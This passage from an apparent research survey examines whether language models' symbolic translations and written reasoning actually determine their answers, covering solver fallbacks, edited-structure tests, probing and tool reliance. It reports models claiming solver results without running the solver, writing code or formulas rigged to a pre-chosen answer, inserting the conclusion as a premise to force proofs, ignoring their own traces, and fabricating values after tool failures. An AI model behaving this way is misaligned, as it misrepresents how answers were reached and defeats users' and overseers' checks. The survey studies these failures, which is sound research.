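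Fallbacks can also distort comparisons between systems. When Wang and colleagues tested Logic-LM with GPT-4 on their ProofWriter problems, fewer than 10% of the formalisations ran. Logic-LM scored 62.3% and chain of thought 61.3%. The similar scores are unsurprising, since over 90% of Logic-LM's answers came from its chain-of-thought fallback. To interpret overall accuracy, readers also need the execution rate and the separate accuracies of the symbolic route and the fallback.

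These systems record when they use the fallback, but *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of fallback that leaves no record. The researchers gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. Each model translated both into logic and then had to run the solver Z3 to classify the statement. All five sometimes reported a result without running Z3, and the result differed from what Z3 returns for the same formulas. The researchers call this "scope laundering".

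This behaviour raises accuracy scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own verdicts were right 83.0% of the time, while Z3's verdicts on the model's formulas were right 74.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 69.1% and 48.3%, and always giving the most common label would have scored 48%. The researchers attribute the gap to unstated assumptions that the models add and the formulas lack. In a belief problem, a model could write records that omit John's exit, skip the solver, and report that the solver returned "drawer". The answer would be right, but a reader would wrongly believe that it followed from the records.

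### Formulas written to fit an answer

A model can also work out the answer in its reasoning text and then write a formalisation that produces that answer. For the chocolate story, it might conclude that the answer is "drawer" and write a program that just prints it. Less obviously, it might give the solver "John believes the chocolate is in the drawer" as a starting fact. Both programs run and print the right answer.

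*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts at scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. Three open models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen, each wrote reasoning text and then a program, and the prompt told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the reasoning texts, the model still tried or ruled out possible solutions, and in 77% it reached a complete answer.

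Most programs then ignored that answer and searched for a solution from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the reasoning text:

- 47 printed its answer without computing anything. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of these, all for one meeting-planning task in Python.
- 88 computed an answer but had some of the decisions already written into the code.
- 28 did search, but in an order chosen so that they would arrive at the answer in the reasoning text.

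When the reasoning text was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer produced a right one, and only one of the 13 with decisions written in did. Of the 84 programs that searched independently, 32% found a right answer. All 26 programs that printed a right answer from the reasoning text passed the test, so testing the output can't distinguish them from programs that actually search.

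Agreement between the program and the reasoning text doesn't prove copying either. Independent programs printed the same answer as the reasoning text 88% of the time, mostly because both were right. But 37 of the 84 independent programs mentioned above printed the same wrong answer as the text, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing either one.

Amonkar and colleagues also tried to stop the models from solving problems in advance. Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of reasoning text spent on solving by about a quarter. Replacing names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", which got their values only when the program ran, removed 97% of that text with no loss of accuracy on two scheduling tasks. A model can't work out a meeting time without knowing when people are free. Placeholders would probably help less with belief stories, where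 the answer depends on who was present at each event. The model has to know that to translate the story, so calling a drawer "Place1" hides very little.

Kim and colleagues tested whether models would distort a translation to make a proof succeed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and wrote the proofs themselves. In some runs, the prompt specified which answer to prove, whether or not it was right. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof when a single call produced both the translation and the proof. In 124 cases where a model had proved a wrong answer, a language-model judge classed 77% of the translations as faithful.

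Separating translation from proof made things worse. One call wrote the translation, and a second had to prove the conclusion without changing that translation. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and more than half of the added premises were the conclusion itself. It tended to add premises after a first attempt at a proof had failed.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed a translation at the second stage, but some of its translations were already wrong. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't connect Tokyo with the last summer Olympics, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then answered "uncertain", apparently because it recognised that the proof was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 made the translated premise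 identical to the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded, and the answer, "true", was right. Comparing the two stages catches GPT-5's added premise but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which was the same at both stages. The judge missed the mistranslation too.

### Comparing several translations

Comparing several translations of the same problem can reveal errors even when the right translation isn't known. LINC takes a majority vote over ten. Disagreement is also a useful warning, since translations that lead to different answers can't all be right. When Kim and colleagues ran each problem three times, the two-stage method gave the same answer every time for only 61 to 72% of problems, compared with 82 to 94% for the single call. In one case, one of the runs turned a premise about "someone" into a claim about everyone.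 Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the runs can make the same mistake.

Another version asks the model to prove opposite answers. For the chocolate story, one run would try to prove that John thinks "drawer" and another that he thinks "table". If both succeed, at least one translation is wrong or the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of 203 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Many of these cases came from errors in the benchmark. Eight problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, and excluding them left at most four cases for any combination of model and prompt.

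### Translating back into English

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation in four steps:

1. The model translates a text into formulas.
2. A fresh call, which doesn't see the original text, translates the formulas back into English.
3. Another fresh call translates that English into formulas again.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which one set of formulas is true and the other false. If there is none, the two are equivalent and the translation passes.

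They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Across both models, 258 of 453 translations (57%) passed on the first attempt. When a translation failed, the model selected a step as the source of the error and redid it and the later steps, up to three times. These retries raised the number that passed to 378 (83%).

A separate, smaller model compared each original rule with the English from step 2. Before repair, it judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the translations that passed and 24% of those that failed. After repair, 120 more translations passed, and the rate among passing translations was still 15%. The repairs therefore don't seem to have produced formulas that agree with each other but not with the rule.

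Still, passing is only moderate evidence that a translation is faithful. In a small check by one of the researchers, 13 of 14 passing translations were faithful, but so were 8 of 11 that failed, which suggests that the mistake was often in a later step. The method also misses errors that survive the round trip. If the first translation omits John's exit, the English version will describe only Mary moving the chocolate while both were in the story, the second translation will omit the exit too, and the solver will find the two translations equivalent. Comparing the English version with the original story could catch this, but would require a language model or a person.

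Like the working memory for rules, the equivalence check needs a shared vocabulary. For each area of law, Amrollahi and colleagues put a fixed list of nearly 200 predicates in every prompt. They drafted and revised these lists partly by hand, much as Yi and colleagues wrote the domain for PDDL-Mind.

Solvers can also check a translation by testing what follows from it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) does this for mathematical statements, because a statement can be true and provable without being the intended one. For the chocolate story, the system could test whether the translation implies that John was in the room when Mary moved the chocolate. Comparing the result with the text would show that the translation left out John's exit, even if the solver happened to answer the question about Mary's belief correctly.

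### Judges and abstaining

A language model can also judge a translation directly, but such judges miss subtle changes in meaning. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of their judge's decisions by hand and found six errors it had missed, as well as correct translations it had rejected. In one case, a model translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a translation is faithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on mathematical statements after removing the context and assumptions needed to interpret them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, identified only 28.2% of the undecidable cases as undecidable. People also find such cases hard. Two annotators of the confidentiality agreements agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mainly about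 whether a statement followed from the clause or needed an extra assumption. The same problem arises when a story doesn't mention whether John looked back as he left.

The remaining option is to abstain when the symbolic route fails. Without its fallback, the working memory would have answered 69% of the CLUTRR problems, all correctly, and 56% of the AR-LSAT problems, with 93% accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' single-call tests, models that were free to choose their answer were right 94 to 98% of the time when they answered "true" or "false". With the confidentiality agreements, Claude wrongly found that a statement followed in 20.3% of cases without Z3 and 3.9% with it, but using Z3 also raised the share of cases in which Claude missed a statement that did follow, from 2.5% to 5.4%.

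Abstaining only helps with errors that the system detects. ToM-LM abstains when its code doesn't run, but without fine-tuning, 37% of the answers it did give were wrong.

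## Testing whether the written steps determine the answer

A model may translate a story correctly and still not use the translation to answer. Suppose a model writes a table of beliefs for the chocolate story, enters "drawer" for John and then answers "drawer". The match doesn't show that the answer depended on the table, because the model could have got both from the story. To test causal faithfulness, researchers have to change the table but not the story, and see what the model answers.

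The test matters when the model reads the steps and then produces the answer itself, as in ordinary chain of thought, SymbCoT and PDDL-Mind.

### Hidden hints and damaged chains

The early tests looked at chains of thought written in prose. Young traces these tests to two groups. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. The models' answers moved towards the cue, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the chain short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

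Later studies mostly used hints. Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

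A hint test can show that the written steps omit something that influenced the answer, but not whether the steps themselves had any influence. Testing that requires changing the steps, as Lanham and colleagues did.

### Information flow, damaged steps and resampling

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) splits faithfulness into three properties. Let P be the prompt, S the written steps and A the answer.

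- *Sufficiency:* the steps are enough to predict the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | S) is low.
- *Completeness:* once we know the steps, the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer, so the shared information I(P; A | S) is close to zero.
- *Necessity:* changing the steps changes the answer.

In the chocolate story, if the record omits John's exit but the model still answers "drawer", the record is incomplete, because the exit affected the answer without appearing in the steps. A correct record that the model does not use is sufficient but not necessary.

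Jia and colleagues measured necessity in two ways. One blocks the model's access to its steps while it writes the answer and records how much the answer probabilities shift. The other estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each word, then calculates the steps' share of that sensitivity. They tried both on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language-model judges had found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The sensitivity measure also ranked Qwen as more faithful than DeepSeek, but the blocking measure ranked it lower.

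With only two models to rank, a useless measure would get the order right half the time, so the sensitivity measure's success isn't strong support for it. The blocking measure's failure is more informative, because hiding the steps and checking whether the answer changes is the obvious way to test whether the steps are necessary, and here it ranked the models in the wrong order.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, damaged one step at a time. They took chains that led to the right answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and asked for the answer. Let L be the model's margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its score for the best alternative. The effect of the damage is:

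(L_clean − L_damaged) / |L_clean| × 100

A value of 100 means the margin disappeared, 0 means the error made no difference, and a negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer. On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96. On PrOntoQA's generated deductions, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on the same deductions while getting 99.0% of them right, so it evidently didn't need the chain it had written.

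These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The method also removes every later step when it damages an early one, so a large drop may come from the missing steps rather than the error. Ye and colleagues also found that steps in roughly the last 15 to 30% of a chain had little or no useful effect. But damaging a late step leaves the earlier ones intact, and those may be enough to finish the problem.

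In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) left the chain unedited but stopped it after each step, had the model complete it 50 times, and measured the share of completions that reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added. In one geometry problem, two steps that both begin by raising a possible mistake look equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score the measurements would allow. A reader who finds a step convincing therefore has little evidence that it affected the answer.

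In the same measurements, Du and colleagues found that the share of responses likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode. They make the stronger claim that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". This doesn't follow, because each of the 50 completions contains further reasoning. A high share of correct completions at the start may only mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

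### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

A training experiment suggests one way in which written steps lose their influence. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small networks from scratch on two million short calculations. A typical one is:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

(The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96.) In some training examples, they replaced the number in the middle step, here 18, with a random one and kept the correct final answer. They also put errors into some prompts.

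After training, the researchers changed the middle step and looked at the answer that followed. If 18 becomes 50, a network that follows the step answers 31 (50 − 19), while one that skips the step and works from the prompt still answers 96. The networks followed the step when few of the training examples contained bad steps. They skipped it above a certain error rate, which depended on how many prompts were also wrong. This makes sense for predicting the training data, because a middle step that is often wrong is a poor guide to the answer.

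With error-free training data, following the step and skipping it would both have produced perfect predictions, but the networks still learned to follow it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward the simpler rule, since following the step takes one operation and skipping it takes two. When they made the prompts longer, so that skipping took three operations, the networks became more faithful. If large models behave similarly, they should ignore their steps mainly when they can easily get the answer without them. A three-layer network that only does sums is weak evidence about large models, but results on code, described below, fit the same pattern.

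### The protocol of *Breaking the Chain*

Ye and colleagues could see that the model lost confidence in the right answer, but not whether it moved to the answer that the damaged step implied. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, solve this by choosing tasks in which the steps determine exactly one answer. The model writes an *intermediate structure* M, and a fixed function C turns M into the answer. If M is a grading checklist, for example, C counts the items marked true.

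1. The model reads the input and writes a structure M and an answer Y.
2. The experimenters compare M with a reference. If M is right, they change it so that C gives a different answer. If M is wrong, they replace it with the reference version.
3. The model sees the original input again, followed by the edited structure M\* as the beginning of its own reply. It only has to add the answer, Y\*.
4. A program checks whether Y = C(M) and whether Y\* = C(M\*).

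The tests used four datasets. In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer with a checklist of six to eight items. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes/no questions about a claim and then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In TabFact, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table of data. In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python function line by line and gives the output.

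Suppose a CRUXEval function adds one to its input and doubles the result, and the input is 3. The model writes y = 4 in its trace and answers 8. The experimenters change the trace to y = 7, so the answer that follows from the trace is now 14. If the model recomputes the answer from the function and the input, it will answer 8 again.

For N problems, the two main scores are:

- F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[y_i = C(m_i)]
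- F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[y_i = C(m_i) and y\*_i = C(m\*_i)]

The symbol 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. F_ID is the share of problems where the model's answer matches its own structure. F_Strong is the share where the answer matches both before and after the edit, while F_OOD considers only whether it matches after the edit. Somov and colleagues focus on the gap F_ID − F_Strong, which they interpret as consistency that is lost under intervention.

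Two cases from RiceChem, both on a question about removing electrons from silicon, show how the scoring works. In the first, Qwen3-8B marked seven checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. When the experimenters changed one item to false, the model gave a 6, so the case counts towards both scores. In the second, the model gave a 6 although it had marked only four items true. When it received the reference checklist, with two true items, it correctly gave a 2. Somov and colleagues rightly call this a successful correction, but it doesn't count towards F_Strong because the original grade didn't match the original checklist.

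### What twelve models did with edited structures

The models came from four families and had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. All were open models from earlier generations, and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. These averages are calculated from the results for each model:

| Dataset | Answer matches before the edit (F_ID) | After the edit (F_OOD) | Both (F_Strong) | Gap |
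|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Somov and colleagues describe the gap on three of the datasets as 18 to 23 points, but this range matches the results only if Qwen3-235B, the largest model, is excluded. With all twelve models, the gaps are about 18, 24 and 24 points.

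The gap between F_ID and F_Strong is a poor measure of whether models ignore edits. It can't be negative, because F_Strong requires everything F_ID does and more. It can also be large for a model that always uses its structure but sometimes makes mistakes. If such a model counts the checklist correctly 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, F_ID is 0.70, F_Strong is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and the gap is 21 points. The average gaps in the study are about that size.

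Comparing the scores before and after the edit is more informative, since careless mistakes should be about equally common in both. On RiceChem, the models followed an edited checklist almost as often as their own. On TabFact, they followed the edited query more often than their own, so the positive gap on that dataset doesn't show that they ignored the edits. On AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, the match rate fell by about 15 points, which careless mistakes can't easily explain.

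The clearest evidence comes from the code traces. The table shows the six Qwen3 models on CRUXEval, with accuracy measured before any edit.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 8B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 14B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 32B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 235B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

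The largest model was the most accurate and agreed most often with its own trace, with an F_ID of 0.74, but it depended on the trace least. After the trace was edited, the model's answer followed it only 17% of the time, and F_Strong was 0.16. If careless mistakes were the only problem, F_Strong would be about 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.55. More likely, the model ran these short functions without using the trace.

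On RiceChem the trend was reversed, and larger models had smaller gaps, between 6 and 15 points for the four largest. The models needed the checklist because a grade is hard to guess from a student's answer without adding up its items. On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and 59% with one.

Models also followed edits that broke a correct structure more often than edits that fixed an incorrect one. This may be partly because the experimenters could fix a structure only if the model had made a mistake in it, and those problems are probably harder.

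### When C becomes a tool

A model may also fail the test because it can't compute C reliably. To avoid this, Somov and colleagues turned C into a tool. The model writes its structure and passes a copy to the tool, whose output counts as the answer. In this version, F_ID and F_Strong measure whether the model passed the right structure to the tool before and after the edit.

With the tool, most of the gaps across the eight models tested fell below 0.03. On AVeriTeC, for example, Qwen3-8B had a gap of 0.41 without the tool and no more than 0.03 with it. (The discussion of the tool experiment gives 0.63 for the gap without the tool, which contradicts the main results.) The main exceptions were on RiceChem, where two of the smallest models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, kept gaps of 0.26 and 0.18, apparently because they had trouble writing a valid tool call.

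The small gaps show that the system's answer now depends on the structure, which is what a designer wants, but they don't show that the model has begun to reason from it. The model now only copies a list of trues and falses into a call, and the tool draws the conclusion. A model that would have ignored the edited checklist when answering for itself can still copy it accurately.

Somov and colleagues attribute the original gap mainly to the difficulty of computing C, but for the code traces they attribute it to "active bypass", meaning that capable models skipped the trace and ran the function themselves. The tool experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because copying is easy whichever is true. The evidence for bypass comes from the results without the tool, where the strongest model did worst after the edit. Counting how often that model's answer stayed exactly the same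 would be a more direct check, because a model that bypasses the trace repeats its old answer, while one that struggles with the computation gives various wrong answers.

Difficulty also seems a poor explanation for the AVeriTeC results. There, C only has to turn one to seven yes/no answers into a verdict. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were consistent with its own checklist 72% of the time but with an edited one 41% of the time, even though the edit didn't make the computation harder.

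The tool also made the answers less accurate on three of the four datasets. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, but rose by one point on RiceChem. Many of the models' structures were wrong, and without the tool a model could still reach the right answer by ignoring them. Solvers for rule problems involve the same trade-off between accuracy and making the answer follow from the written steps.

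### Stronger instructions and preference training

If an edited checklist entry contradicts the text directly above it, a model might reasonably treat the entry as a mistake and follow the text. The standard prompt doesn't mention that the structure may have been changed. Somov and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that warns of outside changes and gives the structure priority, and a stronger version that calls the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH".

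The reported improvement is limited and inconsistent, and the evidence comes mainly from two models with 8 billion parameters. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1-8B's F_Strong fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on RiceChem and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on AVeriTeC.

The full results in the appendix look better for larger models. On AVeriTeC, the strongest prompt raised F_Strong from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-70B. Apparently, these models could already follow the edited checklist but needed a clear instruction to do so. Qwen3-235B improved on RiceChem, from 0.70 to 0.86, but its accuracy on AVeriTeC dropped from 40% to zero, which looks more like a failure to produce a usable answer than a change in reasoning. On code traces, the prompts barely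 changed its F_Strong, which stayed at around 0.15 because the model still ran the code itself.

The other remedy was to train the two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation. The experimenters gave them pairs of responses to an edited structure and trained them to prefer the response that followed the edit over the one that kept the old answer.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, F_Strong before | After training | Llama-3.1-8B, F_Strong before | After training |
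|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Only Qwen's gain on RiceChem clearly supports Somov and colleagues' description of the improvement as substantial. Llama's 12-point gain on code traces is smaller than the 14-point standard deviation across three training runs. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong didn't improve. Someone who checked only whether the answers matched the checklists would have concluded that the model had become much more faithful.

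### The same test for a belief table

The protocol carries over to the chocolate story if the model writes a belief table before it answers. Suppose the story also mentions a cupboard that nobody uses. The correct table is:

| Whose view | Where the chocolate is |
|---|---|
| The actual situation | Table |
| John | Drawer |
| Mary | Table |
| Mary's view of John | Drawer |
| John's view of Mary | Drawer |

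The function C looks up the row that the question names. For "Where does John think the chocolate is?", it returns John's entry.

The tester now changes John's entry from "drawer" to "cupboard" and leaves the story alone, so the required answer is "cupboard". Changing the entry to "table" would be a weaker test, because a model that ignored the belief table and reported where the chocolate is would also answer "table". However, nothing in the story supports "cupboard", so a model may well treat the entry as a mistake. The prompt should therefore state that the belief table has priority over the story, and a careful tester would try both edits.

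The other answers should stay the same. The row for Mary's view of John still contains "drawer", so the answer to the second-order question should still be "drawer". If the model answers "cupboard" to both questions, the edit is affecting its answers, but the model is not using the table row by row.

The five invented cases below all use the question about John. They follow the rule in *Breaking the Chain* that the tester introduces an error into a correct entry and corrects a wrong one.

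| Case | Model's own entry | First answer | Entry after the edit (required answer) | Second answer | Match before | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard | Drawer | Yes | No |
| 3 | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard | Table | Yes | No |
| 4 | Table | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | No | Yes |
| 5 | Table | Table | Drawer | Drawer | Yes | Yes |

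Four of the five first answers match the model's own entry, so F_ID is 4/5, or 0.8. Only cases 1 and 5 match both times, so F_Strong is 2/5, or 0.4. F_OOD is 3/5, or 0.6.

In case 2, the model presumably answered from the story, and in case 3 it reported the actual location. Case 4 shows why F_Strong includes the first answer. The second answer matches the corrected table, but the model had already answered "drawer" when the entry was "table", so the correction may have had no effect. A real test would need hundreds of stories with different objects and places, including some in which the person saw the move.

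The test needs a rule that determines the answer from the written steps. SymbolicToM's graphs come close to providing one, because each graph gives a single location for each object. PDDL-Mind's traces record what John saw but not what he believes, so the tester would have to add a rule, such as "John believes the object is where he last saw it." Questions about goals have no such rule. If a trace shows that Karen passed over a bag of chips, removing that line should make the chips a more likely goal, but the remaining lines still wouldn't determine what she wants.

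A model that passes, as in case 1, may still have computed the answer "drawer" before it filled in John's row. Detecting this requires evidence from the model's internal activations.

### Whether models use a result that a solver returns

When a language model writes the final answer from a solver's result, the answer can also differ from that result. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) notes that earlier work had not studied the difference between a solver's verdict and the answer the user receives. Most of the evidence concerns calculators, code and look-up tools.

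Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to write Python while solving maths problems. In one example, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18. Such cases made up at least 15% of wrong answers, though a smaller share of all problems, for every combination of four models and four datasets. When a model got a problem wrong and its reasoning disagreed with the code, it followed its own reasoning more than half the time. A language model classified these cases.

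Xu and colleagues calculated a score for the model's confidence in each piece of code as it generated the code. They then prompted the model to accept the result if the score was high and to reconsider it otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. On a belief problem, though, a model can have high confidence in a formalisation that omits John's exit.

Models ignore a result less often when they only have to look something up. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably memorised. Seventeen models ignored the returned value in 0.67 to 5.48% of the tasks. The other two, the older Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, ignored it in 11.17% and 30.43%. A more common failure was not calling the tool at all, which even the best model did in about 12% of the tasks. The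 solver may therefore never run in a system that lets the model decide whether to call it.

Other experiments find that models rely too much on tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models do calculations with a code tool and secretly replaced its output with a wrong number. The models gave the wrong number as their answer in 35.5% of cases. The rate was almost the same, 33.5%, on problems they had solved without the tool. The rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. Some models questioned the number in their reasoning, and even worked out the right one, but still gave the wrong one without a warning. The same wrong numbers had much less influence when they came from the user instead of the tool.

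Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. If the answer changes with the tool's output, the output is influencing it, as causal faithfulness requires. But a model that follows a wrong output will also be wrong. For example, if a solver returns "table" because the records omit John's exit, the model can give the correct answer, "drawer", only by contradicting its records. Yang and colleagues found that instructing models to verify tool results reduced their use of wrong results and largely preserved accuracy when the tool was right. In a solver-based system, the model should also report any disagreement with the solver so that someone can look for the error in the translation.

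How a solver reports failure also affects whether the model answers honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,024 tasks in which the tool never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the models never made up a value. When it reported success but returned something empty, cut off or corrupted, the rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3%. PDDL-Mind's program carries a similar risk when it silently skips an action.

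## Comparing the symbolic steps with the model's internal computation

Editing a belief table can show whether a model's answer depends on the table, but not how the model filled the table in. It may have tracked John's belief much as a solver would, or it may have reached "drawer" some other way. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the model computes between reading the story and writing a word.

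### Reading activations and replacing them

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of thousands of numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In today's chat models, information doesn't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, so a token's activation contains information only about the text up to and including that token.

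*Probing* tests whether activations contain a given property. Researchers collect activations for many texts, label each text with the property, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. For a yes/no property, the usual choice is a linear probe:

ŷ = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas used probes on texts about beakers to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that described it at the start. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reports that probes in the 2021 paper reached up to 97% accuracy. Editing the activations to represent a full beaker as empty also changed what the model wrote next.

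A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Patching* tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and let that run continue. If the answer changes as predicted, the activation helped to produce the answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats two cautions from earlier work on the method. Results can vary a lot with the choice of prompts and measure, and a successful patch shows a causal contribution in one set-up but does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

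### Early probes for other people's beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested Mistral-7B on stories from BigToM. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", then probed each attention head for whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads predicted the truth accurately. On Noor's belief, most did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

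They then shifted the activations of the best heads in the direction that marked a statement as false but believed by the character. The table shows accuracy on questions about belief.

| Model | Character saw the change (%) | Character missed it (%) | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

Pushes in random directions had almost no effect, so the direction matters. But only Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek seems mostly to have shifted towards the outdated belief, whether or not the character had seen the change.

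*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this kind of probing to models that process images and video, and again found that linear probes could separate the characters' beliefs. However, the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model's representation of the true situation is fairly stable, while its representation of another person's belief changes with wording that shouldn't matter.

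*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) found a similar weakness in models' answers. When asked about a character who always knows where the object is, Olmo2 13B gave answers that varied with what a different character knew and with the use of verbs such as "thinks". In the chocolate story, this would mean giving a different answer about Mary depending on whether John watched her, which can't happen in a program with a separate entry for Mary.

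### The restaurant stories

Probes locate information but don't show how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced this process from start to finish in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They wrote their own dataset of stories, CausalToM, because patching requires pairs of stories that differ only in the detail being tested.

In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Bob believes the bottle contains beer. If the question is what he believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", because under the prompt's rules characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. Some stories add two sentences about who can observe whom.

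Nobody in the stories refills a container, so a character has either a correct belief about its contents or none. The paper's conclusion mentions false beliefs, but its evidence on them comes from a smaller set of tests on BigToM.

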